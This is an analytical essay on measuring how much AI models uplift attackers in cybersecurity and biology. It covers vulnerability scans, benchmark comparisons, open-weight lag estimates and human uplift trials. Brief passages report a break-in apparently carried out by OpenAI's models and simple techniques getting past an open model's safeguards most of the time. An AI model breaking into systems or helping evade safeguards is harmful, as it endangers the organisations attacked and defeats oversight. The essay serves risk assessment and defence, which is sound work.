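Reports from software projects looked just as contradictory. cURL, a small program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos scan that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. His team concluded that one was a real, low-severity vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that it might do better on other code, and said that modern AI tools in general were far better than older tools.

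Mozilla, meanwhile, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of them.

The obvious explanation is that the two programs differ. A browser is enormous and handles untrusted material from every website it opens, while cURL does a narrower job and several AI tools had already searched its code. The figure of 271 also doesn't measure marginal uplift, because Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 genuine bugs found with the older Opus 4.6, and nobody knows how many more that model would have found with Mythos Preview's budget. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but noted that extra spending could account for some of the rise.

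AISLE disputes the idea that cURL had few flaws left to find. It says it ran its own system on the code after Stenberg's team had fixed the Mythos finding and found six more vulnerabilities, each of which received an official identifier. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low, after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. So cURL still had flaws that the scan had not found.

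It is less certain that AISLE's system is better than Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. One critic objected that AISLE had been scanning cURL for months, while Mythos Preview had only one pass. AISLE replied that its later search was also one pass in the same sense. But both systems run many analyses in parallel, so a single pass can involve almost any amount of computing and preparation. The score of six to one shows that AISLE's search was more productive, but we can't tell why without knowing how much computing and preparation went into each search.

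Another effort to find flaws in cURL with AI had a lower rate of false alarms. Stenberg wrote that 41 of its 45 findings were real problems, compared with two of the five from the Mythos scan, counting the ordinary bug. He also described the problems found by the other effort as trivial in severity and was reconsidering whether to keep taking part in it.

### Comparing models or whole systems

AISLE argues more broadly that people should stop comparing models in isolation. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which Fort wrote after the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos, sets out the public record of who found which vulnerabilities. Anthropic and AISLE were each credited with finding three in FreeBSD over the same period. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE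 had reported 63 days before Anthropic did. AISLE got these results with widely available models. Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding vulnerabilities but makes no such claim about writing exploits.

The public record is good evidence that a specialised system can find serious flaws without Mythos. It is weaker evidence of how such a system compares with Mythos, because credits for finding flaws don't show how hard each company looked, and in April most of what Anthropic had found was still secret.

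In the formula V(A + M) − V(A), the baseline A includes scaffolds and skilled people as well as models, so the right comparison is between the best system the actor could build with M and the best it could build without M. AISLE's system took a specialist team a long time to develop. A hostile state could build something similar, so AISLE's results raise a state's baseline considerably. The gang that wants to lock a hospital's records probably couldn't, unless somebody published a scaffold of that quality. Some of the necessary knowledge is already public. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) mentions an open blueprint for such work from Cisco, and reports that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

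A good scaffold also helps M, a point often left out of arguments about systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model finds 10% of the flaws in a program on its own and 40% inside a good scaffold, while M finds 30% on its own. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 if the scaffold lifts M to 45%, but doubles to 40 if it lifts M to 80%. Telling these cases apart takes four measurements, each model with and without the scaffold, and AISLE's comparison did not include Mythos Preview inside AISLE's system. XBOW did test Mythos Preview inside its own system, where it still missed far fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, so good scaffolding did not eliminate the difference, at least for that pair of models.

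### Results from newer models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to figures from Anthropic that Epoch AI collected, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs on the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete multi-step attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between the two Mythos models.

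Two months later, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gave a very different ranking. It covers only one type of flaw, in which a website lets one user reach another user's records. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 examples in four programs. Recall is the share of those examples that a model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

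| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K3, best run (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 and ranked 15th out of 17 on recall. GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, did slightly better on both measures at $4.29 a run.

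But Semgrep tested Mythos under different conditions from the other models. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a standard prompt. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and fixed matching rules to score the others. The company acknowledges these differences, and its own data show how much the scaffold, the software around a model, can matter. On the same flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 6.5 times as high in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst. The model did worse than Mythos in one of the three.

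The low ranking therefore applies to Mythos as Anthropic sold it in August, for one type of flaw. An attacker looking for that type had better and cheaper choices, including two that no company could withdraw. The result has little bearing on ExploitBench, which tested browser exploitation, a skill the table does not cover.

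## Measuring how long a model stays ahead

A model's marginal uplift usually shrinks over time because every few months a developer publishes a better open-weight model, which raises the baseline. In the hospital example, M's uplift of two percentage points disappears once anyone can download a model as good as M.

An assessor who asks in April whether other models can match a given model's capability may get a different answer in October. Lead time, the time until other available models match that capability, is therefore often more useful than a yes or no. Restricting one model mostly delays hostile actors' access to the capability, and officials can compare that delay with the time they need to write a rule or that hospitals need to repair their software. Nobody can observe the full lead of a model that is still ahead, so analysts measure how far today's open-weight models lag behind older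 closed ones and assume that the newest closed model will stay ahead for about as long.

### Calculating a lag

The calculation is easiest to follow for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to score that high, at the start of September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days at release and 93 days by 3 December.

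Both figures are correct. The first measures how quickly Moonshot caught up, and the second measures the age of the closed model that an attacker can now match with an open one. The second figure grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Confusing the two can make an estimate of a model's lead months too long or too short.

For hacking ability, the analyst first chooses tasks hard enough that even the best models fail some, preferably ones that no developer could have trained on. Every model, old and new, then attempts them under the same conditions. The analyst combines the results into one score per model, lists the closed models by release date and finds the first to reach the open model's score.

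Combining the results is the hard part, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The American centre CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. In spring 2026, CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The method assumes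 that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a poor fit for a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them.

### Epoch AI's index and AISI's tests

The cyber index that Epoch AI built to judge Mythos Preview allows for tasks that nobody could solve. In ExploitGym, for example, only an estimated 60 to 70% of the flaws permit the required attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied the index to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

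| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Leading closed models in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between a closed model from March and two from April. Counting back from October gives a lag of six to seven months, though counting from GLM-5.3's release in August would give four to five. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

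Britain's AISI measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier by comparing release dates. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated company network, with ten runs per model, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

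The low end of the 4 to 7 month range comes from short tasks and the high end from long attacks, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate. AISI considers the long-attack comparison weaker because it covers few networks and because AISI can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

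Besides counting from different dates, the two methods use different data. AISI runs its own tests under its own conditions and matches each open model to the closed models that performed most like it. Epoch AI fits a single index to scores published by many organisations, which covers more kinds of task, but the testers used different scaffolds and budgets. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's short tasks and networks. A third estimate, from Lyptus Research, is based on how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. It put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

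A shorter lag between open and closed models does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because progress has sped up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, so the gap may not have narrowed.

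AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the latest result, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that the gap had broadly held. Mythos 5 came out in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is four months, or five if measured to the release of the weights. It would be longer if Mythos Preview, which is only modestly weaker than Mythos 5, could have done as well in April.

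### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese models and compared them with American ones. It downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own servers. Before testing a model, it reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that the model is working properly. It gives the Chinese and American models the same scaffold and token budget. In its July 2026 evaluation, it also switched off the filters around the American models so that refusals would not hide their ability.

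Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trailed American models depended heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had committed in advance to nine benchmarks, two of them never fully published, found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's comparison covers five subjects, including mathematics and science. In the only hacking benchmark, a set of 285 difficult exercises, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

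In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, but only with the older GPT-5.2 overall. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest American model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
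| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The Kimi models show how unevenly Chinese models have caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was then the most capable Chinese model, but CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Eight months later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed its successor, Kimi K3, clearly above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2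 averaged step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

A yes-or-no assessment of Kimi K3 could therefore have produced either answer. UK AISI and CAISI did not say how many months the model lagged, which was prudent because they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

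GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### Turning months into attacks

A rough calculation shows what a lead could be worth. Suppose criminals make ten attempts a month to break into hospitals, and access to M raises the chance of success of each attempt by three percentage points. Over a lead of L months, M then adds

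10 × 0.03 × L

successful attacks. A six-month lead gives 1.8 and a four-month lead 1.2, so the two extra months are worth 0.6 of an attack on average.

This assumes that the criminals could use M from the first day if nobody restricted it, and that a restriction would keep it from them completely. It also assumes that M's advantage stays at three points until an open model catches up, then disappears at once. If the advantage shrinks steadily instead, the totals halve to 0.9 and 0.6. Finally, it assumes that the criminals would keep attacking at the same rate without M. If they wait for the open model instead, the restriction postpones attacks and prevents fewer of them.

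The assumption about the number of attempts matters most. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 10% of the time without M and 13% of the time with it, and that M saves enough work for the criminals to make 20 attempts a month instead of 10. They then go from 1 success a month to 2.6. Over six months M adds 9.6 successful attacks, more than five times the original estimate.

### What can distort a lag

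Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models already score about as high as anyone can, make a lag look too short. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's figures for two benchmarks. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce crashes from known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym essentially saturated, so the CyberGym scores are weak evidence that GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5, which came out in June, by two months at most. AISI has avoided this problem for now by testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on harder networks.

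The opposite error could occur if a developer deliberately made an open model bad at hacking, for example by leaving the relevant material out of its training. Tests of the published model would show a long lag, but anyone with the weights could train the skill back in, which is why some developers try this themselves before publishing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can add. The reporters Baptista and Chen note that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but was trained for longer on more varied tasks. In two months the ExploitBench score rose from between 21 and 24% in government tests to 54% in Z.ai's own. The set-ups may differ, but hardly enough to explain a doubling. Few criminals could afford such training, so tests of the published model are a fair measure of what most criminals can do with it, but a state could train it further.

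Unreleased models make a lead harder to measure, whether they belong to the leading company or to its rivals. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score in private well before they sell a model that achieves it. This lengthens the company's real lead but doesn't help outside attackers unless they steal the weights. A hostile state may also be able to use its own country's models before anyone publishes them. The Chinese security company 360 said in June 2026 that its vulnerability-finding system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, had matched Mythos. If so, Mythos Preview's lead over the tools available to the Chinese state may have lasted only two months.

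Developers behind the leader may also depend on it, because distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets them catch up faster than they could alone. A lag measured while closed models were on sale may therefore understate the lag under a restriction, since restricting M would also deprive other developers of outputs to train on. People disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation copies. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum's claim that unauthorised copies fall short of the original but seem comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic replies that this is no longer consistently true and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was two months on its developer's tests and eight on CAISI's, which fits the memorandum's point about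 selected benchmarks but doesn't show that the model was distilled.

A lag also leaves out price. A cheap model of middling ability doesn't affect the lag because it never sets a record, but it can put an older capability within reach of many more people. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developer's prices. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. American companies sell cheap models too. CAISI rated GPT-5.4 mini slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, and DeepSeek's model was cheaper on only five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

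As in XBOW's test, a lower price can also make up for some of a model's lower ability. The Decoder reports that with two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take 10.5 hours. If an open model is cheaper per token and gains as much from a larger token budget, it will lag less at equal cost than at equal tokens.

### Whether a few months matter

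A short lag could mean that restricting a model achieves little. Officials may need weeks to agree on a rule, and by the time it takes effect, the capability will soon be available in a form that nobody can withdraw. According to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, XBOW remarked that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier. A restriction aimed at the capability of late 2025 would have applied to something that anyone could download by June.

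In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence of much change. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing risk rather than a new kind. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", he largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

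His argument has a gap even without Black October. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent four months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. A calm September is therefore weak evidence of how the world would have coped with such a model in April, without that head start.

The main argument on the other side is that the head start helped defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that the limited release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its caution worked, and the number of fixes deployed by August would be a better measure of how much the head start helped than the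 number of vulnerabilities found.

A published fix can help attackers until users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The computing for one attack cost about $1,000. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore gives attackers thousands of clues, unless software makers also deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

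Repairs that do reach users keep preventing attacks after the lead ends, an effect the earlier calculation did not include. Suppose the work done during a four-month lead lowers the success rate of attacks by one percentage point over the following year. At ten attempts a month, that prevents another 1.2 successful attacks, as many as the restriction prevented directly. Without repairs, the benefit ends when the open model arrives, so the same four months can prevent twice as many successful attacks in a country that has organised its defenders.

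Restricting a model also hurts some defenders, though. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. A hospital outside the group of trusted partners would have had the same choice between an open model and no help.

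## Trials with people in biology

To find out how much a model would help an untrained person in biology, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model on the same task. Testers can let a model try to hack a network and have a computer check the result, but in biology, even after the best advice, somebody still has to get the materials, handle them properly and notice when an experiment is going wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

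### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are studying. Undergraduates with little laboratory experience can stand in for a novice, and biologists with doctorates for an expert who has never worked on weapons. The researchers assign participants to two groups at random, so that talent and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. The control group gets the baseline, which in most trials is the internet without AI tools. The other group gets the same plus the model, often without safeguards, to measure the model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Ideally, the graders don't know who had the model. The difference between the groups' success rates estimates V(A + M) − V(A) for that kind of person and that task.

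Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute task. In some trials, participants only write a plan. In others, they practise the relevant techniques in a laboratory on harmless materials. A plan takes a few days to write and laboratory work can take months, so most trials test plans.

Readers of company reports also have to check what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 rules for such trials, notes that OpenAI rarely uses the term and has applied it to improvements between model versions rather than improvements in what people can do.

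### OpenAI and RAND in 2024

OpenAI and the research institute RAND both published trials in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Some had only the internet, and the others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. They answered questions about creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of ten. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance differences between the groups could easily have produced it.

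In RAND's trial, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people planned attacks in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models still had their safeguards and participants ran into refusals, so the result partly reflects how well the safeguards worked. The trial was better designed for measuring marginal uplift than most later ones because it included two models as well as a group without AI, but it had far too few teams to detect a difference between the two models.

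### Larger effects on paper

Later trials of written work found more uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no trials for the six other developers it reviewed, apparently omitting OpenAI's 2024 study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections.

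Britain's AISI produced the finding that CSIS cited, that nonexperts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in likelihood is smaller. If 10% of the people with only the internet had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with the model, which is 3.4 times as likely. If half had succeeded without it, 82% would have succeeded with it, which is only 1.6 times as likely. An assessor who wants to estimate V needs both success rates as well as the ratio.

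AISI also reported that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That counts as uplift only if similar novices would have failed without the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with several leading models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer. Both this study and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The trial was only partly randomized. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked under one condition.

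One set of problems was an exception, with participants scoring 0.58 without a model and 0.53 with models, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everybody the key scientific paper. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right knowledge, and an actor who already has the paper would gain little from a model. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

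### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial gave a very different result. In summer 2025 the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

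Half the participants could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessment so the assessors could not guess who had produced each one.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

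Other measures were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the procedures, and more of the people with models completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete each step of a procedure before reaching the next, so a small early lead is counted repeatedly. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves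 less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Some benefit still seems more likely than none.

The participants' habits help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette and what healthy cells look like. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Four in ten people never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the people with models came to think the models were helping less, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

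The earlier Los Alamos pilot had a similar result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. Access to a model made no significant difference, although the results were slightly better with it.

### How both results can be true

A novice needs more than a feasible plan, so a laboratory trial may not detect an improvement in planning even if it carries over fully to the success rate. Suppose a model raises the share of people who can write a workable plan from 10% to 34%, and one in twenty people with such a plan can carry it out. Overall success rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. The model still makes success 3.4 times as likely, but a trial with 77 people per group would average about 0.4 successes without the model and 1.3 with it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

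This explains only part of the difference. In the actual trial, 6.6% of the control group succeeded, and the data are hard to reconcile with a model making success more than 2.6 times as likely. Some of the advantage seen on written tasks probably does disappear in lab work, at least for those models and tasks.

Models should help people more with written plans than with laboratory work. People in Active Site's laboratory could try each task as often as they liked, and they could see from dead cells that they had made a mistake. Somebody who writes a plan over two days gets no such feedback, so good advice helps them more. Novices are also poor at using the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 0.49 on a test of molecular biology, while novices who had models scored 0.25. A person who can't recognise a wrong answer will carry it into the laboratory, where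 a single wrong reagent can ruin an otherwise correct procedure.

A trained biologist has fewer of these problems, so more of any improvement on paper may carry over into laboratory results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. In June 2026, Anthropic found a similar pattern in its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, where users with more expertise got more out of the model. The finding that novices gained little in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence of how much experts would gain.

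### Comparing a model with its nearest rival

Almost all of these trials compare AI with no AI, so they measure uplift but not marginal uplift. In the hospital example, such a trial would put M's contribution at seven points instead of two. Active Site's participants could use any model from three companies, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of any one model.

A trial with three groups would do better:

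| Group | What it has |
|---|---|
| 1 | The internet |
| 2 | The internet and the best alternative model |
| 3 | The internet, the alternative and the new model |

The marginal uplift is the third group's success rate minus the second's. The third group keeps the alternative because a real attacker would. The first group shows whether AI helps with the task at all. If the second and third groups do equally well and both beat the first, the new model adds little. If all three do equally well, it may be that no model would help with the task, or the participants may not know how to use the models. In either case, the comparison between models means little.

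Anthropic came close to this design in its tests of Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus, and graders looked for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Six biologists had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve also had Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those written with the internet alone. None was complete. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, so working with a biologist does not seem to have improved the model's results.

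The gap of 2.3 failures between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview protocols were better on average but does not call the difference significant. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, so that model apparently helped more than its successor, Opus 4.6. This may be because they had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. If the extra day isn't the reason, chance alone can move the average by a whole failure. The best protocols from the two later groups also had two critical failures each, which matters because an attacker needs only one good protocol.

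Even a clear result would have compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own models. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, which doesn't show how much Mythos Preview adds to what an attacker could already do with rival models.

Two months later, Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5 moved further from the three-group design. In one, five teams each planned a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic reports no control group for this trial, so the uplift is the teams' own impression. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three others used only the internet. Anthropic calls the uplift there significant, but a control group of three is very small.

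The most striking result came from a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three generalists and three with expertise in plant disease, each worked with an AI specialist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places a fifth of the time, so the result is compatible with that explanation. But no team worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without the model, but that estimate has the same weakness as GAO's "weeks or months".

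### Keeping a control group away from AI

Even a simple comparison between people with and without AI is getting harder to run. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that control groups may also use AI after hours. Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

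A trial understates how much a model helps if people in the control group secretly use it. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without the model and 10% with it. If one in five people in the control group secretly uses the model and benefits fully, the group's success rate rises to 6%, and the measured gap shrinks from five percentage points to four.

Some people also no longer want to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* quotes a finding from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that 30% to 50% of the software developers it surveyed withheld some tasks from a trial because they did not want to do them without AI. If biologists come to feel the same, those who agree to join a control group will be an unusual sample. They may also be out of practice at finding information without AI, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

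Both *Cyborg evals* and *we need to get serious about uplift studies* propose comparing people who have the current model with people who have the next one. This is easier because the control group can use AI as usual and has to avoid only one model. If the developer runs the trial before release, nobody outside the company has that model anyway. The comparison also comes much closer to measuring marginal uplift, provided the control group gets the best rival model as well as the developer's previous release. However, without a group that has no AI, a null result could again mean that no model helps with the task.

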